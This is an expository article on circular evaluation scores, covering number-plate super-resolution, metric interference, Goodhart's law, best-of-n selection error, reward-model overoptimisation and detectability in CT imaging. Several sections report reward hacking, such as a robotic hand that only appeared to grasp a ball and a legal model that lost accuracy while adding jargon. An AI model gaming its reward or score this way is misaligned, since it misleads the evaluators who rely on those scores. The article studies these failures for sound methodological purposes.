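# Evaluation scores that a method can optimise: circularity and how to keep a score independent

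## What makes an evaluation circular

An evaluation score is a number that stands in for some quality of a system's outputs, such as how natural a synthetic voice sounds, how faithful a translation is, or whether a doctor could find a lesion in a scan. People use scores because judging the quality itself is slow or expensive. They use them to compare systems and, increasingly, to build them, by training on a score or using it to pick which outputs a user sees. An evaluation becomes circular when the score that grades a system has also shaped that system. A high score may then mean that the outputs are good or only that the system was optimised for the score, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

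### A blurred number plate

Traffic cameras often record number plates at such low resolution that the characters run into each other. In *Enhancing License Plate Super-Resolution*, Nascimento, Laroca and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to sharpen such images, partly for forensic examiners to use. The network is the method, meaning the system under evaluation. The target quality is what an examiner wants from the network, which is a sharpened image with the same characters as the plate on the car, in a form a person can read.

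An examiner would need a long time to go through the 4,000 test images, so Nascimento and colleagues ran a plate-reading program on them and measured the share of plates on which it got all seven characters right. That share is the score, or metric. The program is the observer, the term for whoever or whatever performs a task on an image. An examiner who judged the same images in a study would be a human reader. The program read 1.1% of the blurred plates correctly, 49.8% of the sharpened ones and 98.5% of the originals.

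The training also used a plate-reading program. The program read each sharpened training image, and the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce the program's mistakes, with further penalties for putting a digit where a letter belongs and for departing from the structure of the original photograph. For the test, Nascimento and colleagues used a different reading program, "to prevent biased reconstructions".

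Suppose the network were tested with the same reading program it was trained against. Any reading program has quirks. It might classify a smudge as a B when a person would not recognise it as a letter. Painting that smudge would lower the training loss as much as painting a properly formed B, so the network may learn to paint smudges. The test rate would then climb without the examiner seeing anything more clearly. It would still measure how well this network and this program read plates together, but it would not measure legibility.

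Even without shared training, the score depends on which observer is used. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (2026) tested several reading programs on the same restored plates. Restoration helped all of them at ordinary viewing angles (one program's rate rose from 79.0% to 93.0%), but their rates differed, and the paper concludes that the choice of program "is part of the measured system".

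Number plates are an easy case because the true characters are on record. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks for AI systems mostly measure abstract qualities that have no definite metric. A software engineer and a cognitive scientist may both ask for a test of "mathematical ability" and want different things from it. The score can therefore differ from the target quality even before any method optimises it. Optimisation makes this worse by favouring methods that raise the score, whether or not they improve the quality.

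### The score as a function of itself

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, put the difference between an ordinary and a circular evaluation into two formulas. They work on machine translation, but nothing in the notation depends on that. An ordinary score is

q̂ = M(x, h(x), r)

Here x is the input, such as a sentence to translate or a blurred photograph of a licence plate. The method is h, and h(x) is its output. The reference r is a known good answer, such as a human translation or the actual characters on the plate. M is the metric, and q̂ is the score it returns, which is an estimate of the output's quality. Some metrics don't use r, and some don't use x.

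A circular score is

q̂ = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ is the metric that influenced the output. If M′ and M are the same metric, the output that M scores already depends on M. Pombal and colleagues call this metric interference. They call it direct when a metric chooses among finished outputs, and indirect when it influences the model's parameters θ, so that the output becomes h(x; θ(M)). They expected direct interference to do more damage, and it did in their translation experiments.

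An evaluation can be circular even when M′ and M are different metrics, if they make the same mistakes or, in the paper's terms, correlate with each other more than their shared correlation with human judgement would explain. Two plate-reading programs trained on the same photographs may well misread the same smudges. Switching programs between training and test, as was done for the number plates, was sensible, but the protection this gives depends on how different the two programs are, and only a human reader could check that.

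In the most extreme case, the method and the metric are the same. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BM25, a standard keyword formula for ranking documents in a search. If the relevant documents are defined as the ten that BM25 ranks highest, BM25 gets a perfect score on every query. Nobody would accept that as an evaluation, but people do accept less obvious versions of the same circularity.

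A score is independent of a method if it played no part in building or choosing the method and its errors do not overlap with those of a score that did. A fixed score is one whose task, formula, data and decision rule were settled before the methods it compares existed. Detectability, a measure of how well an observer can tell whether a signal is present in an image, can be fixed in this way. A fixed score cannot be adapted to the method, but it may not be independent, because developers can still adapt the method to the score. For example, the structural-similarity formula SSIM existed long before the plate-sharpening network, but the network's developers included it in their training loss.

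### How a score gets into a method

There are at least six routes.

- As a training loss, the score or something close to it is the quantity that training drives down, like the reading program's errors in the number-plate case.
- As a reward, it grades a model's answers, and training makes the highly graded kind more likely; *Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning models, proposes watching the correlation between this stand-in reward and the true one, which drifts towards zero or below when optimisation has gone too far.
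- As a filter on training data, it decides which examples the model learns from, so that the model picks up whatever the metric happens to favour.
- As a selector among outputs, it leaves the model alone and picks one candidate from the several that the model produces.
- As feedback across many attempts, it steers the developers, who look at the result, change a setting and try again, until the benchmark, in the words of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), "leaks information into model development decisions".
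- Through shared features or a shared model, it has the same blind spots as the method, which *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) notes can happen by accident when the same language model writes a text and grades it.

Asking developers whether they trained on the metric will identify its use as a loss or reward, but may miss every other route by which it can influence a method. These routes can also combine. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes search systems that are trained on relevance labels written by a language model and then evaluated by the same model. The systems learn the model's preferences from the labels, and the model then gives higher scores to results that match those preferences.

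### Overfitting, contamination and double dipping

The usual check for overfitting, which is to apply the same score to new data, does not expose circularity. An overfitted method has fitted accidental features of its training data, so a network that has memorised its training plates will score badly on plates it has never met. But a network that has learned a reading program's quirks will produce the same smudges on new plates, and the program will again misread them in a way that raises the score.

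*Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (Nascimento, Lima and colleagues, 2025) keeps every plate in its training set out of its test set, even when the camera caught the same car at a different resolution, because near-duplicates inflate results. This split prevents a network from scoring well by memorising plates, but it doesn't test whether a reading program and an examiner read the same letters. A drop on new data doesn't show much by itself either. The 2024 network design scored 29.9% on this benchmark's photographs from a real road, against 49.8% on artificially degraded plates, but the road images were harder and the reading program was different.

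A developer who tries two hundred settings against one test set can overfit to both the particular items in it and the biases of the metric. Testing on new items with the same metric will reveal the first problem but not the second.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination as information about the answer reaching the system by some route other than the ability that the test claims to measure. It compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had seen the answer key. The leak may be the test item, the source document behind it, a later event that settled the answer, the general pattern of such items, or an answer that the system finds during the test. A private test set prevents only the first of these. The paper's taxonomy excludes the gaming of graders, which changes how the scorer treats an answer without giving the system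 any more information about the right one. The circularity in the number-plate example also lies in the scoring, because the network has no information about the true characters beyond what remains in the blurred image.

Test-set leakage and circularity therefore need different tests. Dietz and colleagues recommend checking for leakage with new topics and new human labels, on which performance should fall if the test set has leaked. They recommend checking for circularity by comparing the evaluation's rankings with those of human judges, since the two should diverge if the evaluation is circular.

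A similar but older problem in statistics is "circular analysis", or double dipping, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In its example, an experiment shows no overall change in how fast a group of neurons fires. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity at baseline, compare each half with that same baseline, and find an effect. Some methodologists have concluded that an analyst may use data only once. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) argues that this rule is too general, and quotes an earlier definition of double dipping, which says that the inference fails when the test statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. Something similar seems right for evaluation scores. If a metric influenced the method at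 some point, that is a reason to look closer, but the damage depends on how far the metric's errors carried over into the score.

### Goodhart's law and a stronger claim

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it the following year as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*).

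Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four things that can happen to a goal as a score is pushed ever higher. If the goal reaches its maximum and the score stays informative, there is no Goodhart effect. In the weak case, the goal stalls below its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum. In the case they call benign, the goal keeps rising towards its maximum, but the correlation between score and goal among the high scorers shrinks to zero. The outputs improve, but the score can no longer be used to tell which of them is best.

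All four outcomes take the goal as given. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) goes further. He argues that evaluation can change the target, whereas Goodhart's law assumes a stable target that the measure fails to track. In his account, researchers treat success on a benchmark as evidence of a capability, then design systems to succeed on it. Over time, the field comes to understand the capability as whatever the benchmark can measure. He calls this loop the circularity problem. This sense of circularity is broader than metric interference, and he also distinguishes it from contamination.

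Kalaitzidis's worked example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously. The proposal draws on traditions in which learning means continuous correction by feedback from an environment. Its tests count how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could pass both without learning this way, because the tests measure only the result, not the process. If the field adopted them, "autonomous learning" would gradually come to mean passing them. He would instead derive the test from the claim, for example by cutting the feedback path and measuring whether the system's adaptation changes.

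This worry doesn't apply to number plates, because no evaluation can change the characters on the car. It applies more to words like "reasoning". If Kalaitzidis is right about those words, using a human judge doesn't fully solve the problem, because the judge may have learned what reasoning looks like from the same benchmarks. But his evidence is an audit of a single proposal, which makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't document a capability whose meaning shifted. He also accepts that his framework should be dropped if the criteria it yields discriminate no better than standard benchmarks.

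### What optimising a score costs

Even so, optimising a score is often the best thing a developer can do. An experiment by Dietz and colleagues shows both the benefit and the cost. They took the 60 best entries to a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a document is to a query, ranked these entries much as human assessors did, disagreeing with them on about 8% of pairs. Dietz and colleagues then re-ordered every entry's results by Umbrela's grades. The human assessors' judgements showed that the results improved, which suggests that building the grader into the system was good engineering.

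Then they graded the re-ordered entries with Umbrela. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while the human assessors' labels gave the same twelve scores between 0.68 and 0.72. Disagreement over which of two systems was better rose to 18% of pairs. Rank agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 means identical orderings), fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20, where a researcher with a new system needs the comparison to be reliable. This is close to a worst case, because the re-ordering used the same labels as the grading, and a real system would have only an approximation of them. The re-ordering did improve the entries, but only the human assessors' labels could show this. If a developer uses Umbrela to build a system, its Umbrela score is no longer evidence that the system is good.

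In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents search for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in a model. After each submission, they receive a score on a "hill-climbing" set of benchmarks, which is intended for optimisation. The agents never see the test examples, and the paper infers from this that they cannot overfit a benchmark. That inference is probably a little too strong, because every returned score carries some information about the test. The main evidence, though, is from held-out results that played no part in choosing the winner, where the top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures studied.

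## Why selecting on a score separates it from quality

A score can overstate quality even when no method has learned to exploit its errors. Generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score is enough. An output can score highly because it is good or because its score happens to be too high, so picking the highest score selects for favourable errors as well as quality.

### How selection picks up error

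Write the score of an output as

S = Q + E

where Q is the output's quality and E is the score's error. Suppose that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, and that they are independent, so that an output's quality carries no information about its error. What quality should an evaluator expect from an output with a given score? In symbols this is E[Q | S], where the E before the bracket stands for "expected value" and not for the error.

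Because Q and E are independent, the covariance of Q and S is simply var(Q), and the variance of S is var(Q) + var(E). For normal variables centred on zero, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. So

E[Q | S] = S · var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a version of this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They interpret it to mean that optimisation is split between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

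Suppose quality and error each have variance 1, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 candidates. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of S is √2, so the winner scores about 3.55 on average. By the formula, half of that, or about 1.77, is quality and the other half is error. Selection still helps, because an average candidate has quality 0, but the gain in score is twice the gain in quality. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 5.45 and has an expected quality of 2.72, so both the quality and the overstatement are larger.

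Selecting on a score separates it from quality only if the score's error varies between candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a score is too high by the same amount for every output, it still ranks the outputs exactly as quality does, so selecting on it does no harm.

### What a second judge reports

Suppose a second judge, with the same amount of error as the first, scores the winner. If the two judges' errors are independent, the selection did not favour the second judge's error, so the second score is on average the true 1.77. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score includes on average half of the first judge's overstatement, which makes it 1.77 + 0.89, or about 2.66.

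Adding more correlated judges doesn't help. A hundred of them would also report 2.66 on average, and their agreement would make the figure look more trustworthy. Correlation also limits a panel that chooses the winner. Averaging two independent judges halves the error variance and raises the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.05. A panel whose members' errors all correlate 0.5 with one another can never do better than those two judges, however large it grows, because averaging cannot remove the error its members share.

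Automatic judges, including translation metrics, often seem to share errors. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether a summary's content could be attributed to the source article, and compared their answers with human labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed with one another on 73%. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features.

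The accuracy figures support this. The models in the comparison matched the human labels on between 70% and 74% of summaries. Two judges who were each right 72% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree on only about 60% of yes-or-no questions. The raters often disagreed, so some of the models' shared mistakes may be errors in the labels. Even so, an evaluator who used one of these models to check another would not learn much.

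### When errors have heavier tails than quality

With independent normal errors, expected quality always rises with the score, though more slowly. This can fail when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the expected quality of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. When the error is independent of quality, this expected quality falls back to the average of all outputs if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, and grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit.

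When a score is the sum of quality and error, and both are normally distributed, a score of 10 is much more likely to come from 5 of each than from 10 of one and 0 of the other. If the error has a heavy tail, an extreme score is more likely to come from one huge error than from moderately large values of both, so it is almost no evidence of quality.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences for best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. They assumed that quality has an upper limit.

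| Error | Quality of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Levels off above the average |
| Student's t (heavy tails) | Returns to the average, after any early gain |
| Normal, but most variable on poor outputs | Can fall below the average |

The last row has no heavy tail, but error is no longer independent of quality, which is just as dangerous. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but mediocre outputs receive noisy scores while very good and very bad ones receive exact scores. The highest scores then all belong to mediocre outputs with lucky errors, so the expected quality of the top scorers returns to average.

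Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same danger for questions with right and wrong answers. Selection succeeds when the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. If right answers have the higher mean score (μ) but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation (σ), accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

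n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_right)² )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, n* is about 23. A developer who tested the score on pairs of answers would find that it is usually higher for the right one, and would miss the problem that begins at about 23 candidates.

Most of the evidence on how often real scores behave like this comes from reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the score distributions looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance.

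Gui and colleagues found less of a problem. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. Even a large model, Nemotron-340B, was among the six, and its selections got worse as soon as it had more than one program to choose from. The difference between the two papers may come partly from the number of candidates. A fault in the top thousandth of scores hardly affects a choice among 32, and Gui and colleagues warn that good results with one pool of answers don't guarantee good results with a larger one.

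When developers train a model on a reward instead of selecting among its outputs, they usually add a penalty for diverging from the original model. The standard measure of this divergence is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its original one. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep producing outputs for which the reward is accurate.

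Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores have a heavy tail, a model can have an enormous average score and almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet be no better than it. Take all the outputs that score above a threshold t, and raise their combined probability to c/t for some constant c. This adds about c to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about c/t times the logarithm of how rare those outputs were. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises. The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues consider other outcomes more likely under the usual KL penalty.

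Best-of-n selection is less exposed to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, a 2026 paper, shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the selected response's score can grow no faster than a power of log n. This limits how high the score can rise, but quality can still fall back to the average.

### Whether any score is safe to optimise

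*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely what it would mean for a simplified score never to mislead. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) such that one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

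"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner prefers the two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, no set of rooms scores higher than a set the owner prefers.

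The second proxy is safe only if the robot can't randomise. If it can, one possible policy is to clean the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise do nothing. The proxy gives this policy 0.9 and always cleaning the kitchen 0, but their values to the owner are 0.9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy doesn't help. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is always an unhackable proxy that simplifies or alters the true ranking without being constant.

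This result is strong, but it uses a strict definition. One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever come across it, and Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The definition also covers cases with no random error, such as a fixed formula that gives its highest value to a poor answer. The theorem rules out proving safety from the score alone, so safety has to come from limits on the policies or on how hard anyone optimises.

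*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition of reward hacking that is closer to how evaluators work. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of an existing policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. Evaluators usually validate a metric by checking that it correlates with human judgement on the outputs of existing systems. That correlation may not hold for the outputs of a system optimised for the metric.

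### The gold-model experiment

Most measurements of this effect come from reward models, but there is good reason to apply the findings to evaluation metrics because, as Gehrmann observes, both take a generated text and return a number for how good it is. Developers use the reward model's score to train a model and the metric's score to judge it. Researchers have sometimes used the same score for both purposes. They introduced BLEURT, for example, as a metric for generated text, tested it against human ratings, and then tried it as a reward. Yet papers in the two fields seldom cite each other, and by Gehrmann's count such citations make up fewer than 10% of the papers cited. Citing Goodhart's law, he wants the fields to share methods but not scores.

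Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge a very large number of outputs, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed. They did this with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself using the proxy score as its reward.

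At first both scores rose. Then the gold score turned down while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 100 answers gives a divergence of about 3.6 and a d of about 1.9. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves bent down later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

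One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100 answers, it was a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, so an evaluator can't locate the peak from a few examples.

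Independent normal error cannot produce this fall, because the formula for E[Q | S] implies that the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation pushing answers outside the range where the proxy was reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models, so they also suspect that error and quality depend on each other.

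The experiment also gave evidence against two likely remedies. A KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance from the original model, and acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. A larger language model started from a higher gold score but over-optimised by about the same amount. More training data for the proxy did help, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

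### Later confirmations and revisions

The same rise and fall has since appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without building a separate reward model. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fitted the results for these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts replacing the gold score, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

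These studies rely on stand-in judges or rubrics. *Better Call Reward* has true labels, because its legal questions have known answers. After training, accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 0.43. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Since these answers were checked against true labels, the fall isn't an artefact of using one model to imitate another. The model's answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

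Quality doesn't always rise and then fall as optimisation increases, either. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe this pattern as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs. But as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes, their analysis also has conditions under which quality keeps improving, declines from the start, or declines before it improves, so an imperfect proxy alone doesn't determine how quality changes. They propose hedging, which means optimising less aggressively when the proxy is unreliable. The results of Gui and colleagues fit this range of outcomes better than a universal law, since most of their reward models showed no fault among the top scores.

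The most substantial revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their constants depend on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The K part matches the early rise in Gao's curves and has the same origin as the best-of-100 example, because the largest of n normal draws grows roughly as the square root of log n. The log M part is a limit set by the information in the comparisons. Once K passes log M, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks making the result worse.

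Aouad and colleagues tested the data part with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise it by only about 40%.

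Collecting new comparisons from the model as it changes may help more than starting with a larger set. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the proxy k times during optimisation would add β·d·log k to the final gold score, assuming α and β stay the same each time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports later work in which retraining slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round.

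### What a simulated gold judge cannot show

These experiments define quality as what the gold model prefers. If the gold model scores long answers higher than people would, a proxy that learns this bias from it makes no error that the experiment can detect. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because the set-up captures the mismatch between proxy and labels but not the mismatch between labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would give this behaviour a high score.

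The best-of-100 example shows how much loss of quality a gold score could hide. Suppose the gold score is human-judged quality plus an error, the proxy is the gold score plus another independent error, and quality and both errors each have a variance of 1. The best of 100 candidates by the proxy then has a proxy score of about 4.34, a gold score of about 2.90 and a human-judged quality of about 1.45. The experiment would report the drop from 4.34 to 2.90 but miss the equally large drop from 2.90 to 1.45. The gold curve may also peak at a different point from a human one, so its peak is a poor guide to when a developer should stop.

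A check based on human data avoids part of this problem. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a language model against the first reward model and scored it with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. The second model helps detect errors peculiar to one half of the data, but both halves come from the same collection, so any bias that runs through all of it will raise both scores. Gao and colleagues similarly caution that substantial correlation between the reward models in their own set-up might keep the results from transferring to human judges. Aouad and colleagues, with a gold model more than ten times as large, also leave the test with human preferences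 to future work.

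## Detectability: a score defined before any model is trained

Detectability is how well an observer can tell whether a signal, such as a tumour, is present. Medical physicists use it to compare scanners and the software that turns scanner measurements into pictures. An evaluator can calculate it from a formula and fix every term in that formula before anyone builds the methods to be compared. The gold model in the reward-model experiments, by contrast, was a trained network with biases that nobody could write down.

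### Building the score

The evaluator starts with the task. The simplest task is to decide whether the signal, meaning the object to be found, is present at one place in the image. The evaluator then specifies the signal and the background and noise that might hide it.

Sidky, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *A signal detection model for quantifying over-regularization in non-linear image reconstruction*, did this for a simulated breast CT scanner. CT (computed tomography) reconstructs a slice through the body from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. Their signal was a spot 100 microns wide, smaller than one 350-micron image pixel, on a uniform disc of fat with a rim of skin. A fixed total of 10 billion X-ray photons determined the noise level. They made the spot so faint that even the best possible observer of the raw measurements, given one scan with the spot and one without, would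 identify the scan with the spot only 86.57% of the time. If the spot had been easy to detect, every method would have scored close to 100%, and any loss would have been too small to measure.

Their observer was given the exact signal and the exact background. In other studies the background varies from image to image, as anatomy does from patient to patient, and the observer is given only the background's statistics.

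Next, the evaluator chooses the observer. The ideal observer makes the best use of the data. It divides the probability of the image if the signal is present by its probability if the signal is absent, and answers yes when this ratio is high enough. For realistic anatomy these probabilities are usually too hard to calculate, so evaluators often use the Hotelling observer, the best of the observers that only add up weighted pixel values. *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-Based Image Denoising* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives its weights as K⁻¹Δs, where Δs is the average difference between images with and without the signal, and K is the noise covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each pixel and the covariance of each pair. The weights are small where the noise is strong, and they use correlations between pixels to cancel some of the noise.

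The last choice is the figure of merit. The detectability index, d′, is the distance between the observer's average responses with and without the signal, in units of their spread. For the Hotelling observer,

d′² = Δsᵀ K⁻¹ Δs

The covariance matrix for images of 64 by 64 pixels has almost 17 million entries, and Li and colleagues used 100,000 images of each kind to estimate one. A channelized Hotelling observer needs a much smaller matrix because it first reduces each image to a few numbers, each the output of a filter, or channel, that responds to a certain size or pattern. It then applies the same formula to those numbers. Li and colleagues needed only 2,000 images of each kind for this observer. Some sets of channels imitate human vision, which makes the observer weaker but more like a person.

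The non-prewhitening observer is simpler still. It uses Δs itself as the weights and makes no attempt to correct for noise that is uneven or correlated. Poludniowski, Titternes and Thor (2025), in *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers*, give its detectability as

d′² = (ΔsᵀΔs)² / (ΔsᵀKΔs)

CT physicists usually calculate this from spatial frequencies, where fine detail corresponds to high frequencies and broad shapes to low ones:

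d′² = [ ∫ |W|² T² dν ]² / ∫ |W|² T² N dν

W is the Fourier transform of the signal, T is the fraction of its contrast that the scanner and software preserve at each frequency ν, and N is the noise power at that frequency. A physicist can measure T and N once and then calculate d′ for a lesion of any size.

Many studies convert d′ into AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the observer responds more strongly to a random image with the signal than to a random image without it. If the responses follow normal distributions with equal spread,

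AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because the comparison involves two noisy responses, so their difference has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### A worked example

Suppose the signal raises each of 25 pixels by 0.4 standard deviations of the noise, and the noise is white, meaning equally strong in every pixel and uncorrelated between pixels. The Hotelling formula then reduces to the length of the signal vector divided by the noise standard deviation, ‖Δs‖/σ. Here d′ = √(25 × 0.4²) = 2, so the AUC is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. An observer who could see only one of the pixels would have an AUC of 0.61. Evaluators can also use the white-noise case to test their software, as Sereda and Jha (2026) did in *One Step Is Optimal* before measuring anything with their observer.

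In white noise, the Hotelling and non-prewhitening observers do equally well. If the noise is three times as strong in five of the 25 pixels, the Hotelling observer gives those pixels a ninth of the weight of the others and reaches a d′ of 1.81, or an AUC of 0.90. The non-prewhitening observer weights all 25 equally and reaches a d′ of only 1.24, or an AUC of 0.81. The images are the same, so a reported d′ means little unless the evaluator names the observer.

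### Why the order matters

An evaluator who makes any of these choices after seeing results can use it to favour one method over another without changing any images. Sereda and Jha inserted artificial lesions into low-dose CT images and ran denoising networks on the images. The lesions had contrasts of 40, 80 and 160 Hounsfield units (HU), the CT brightness scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. For networks trained on pairs of low-dose and full-dose images, denoising raised d′ by an average of 2.4% at 40 HU and 1.6% at 80 HU, and lowered it by 6.6% at 160 HU. They reported all three results, but a developer who picked one contrast afterwards could truthfully report either that denoising raised d′ or that it lowered it.

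How large the effect looks also depends on the figure of merit. At 160 HU, d′ fell in all 27 of their runs, which covered three network designs and three kinds of training. But d′ started at about 6, where the AUC is already 0.99999 if responses are normally distributed, and a 6.6% fall in d′ lowers the AUC only to 0.99997. At 40 HU, the small gain in d′ raises the AUC from about 0.857 to 0.863. The loss at 160 HU is good evidence that the networks discard some information about the lesion, but an observer would hardly ever miss such a lesion either way.

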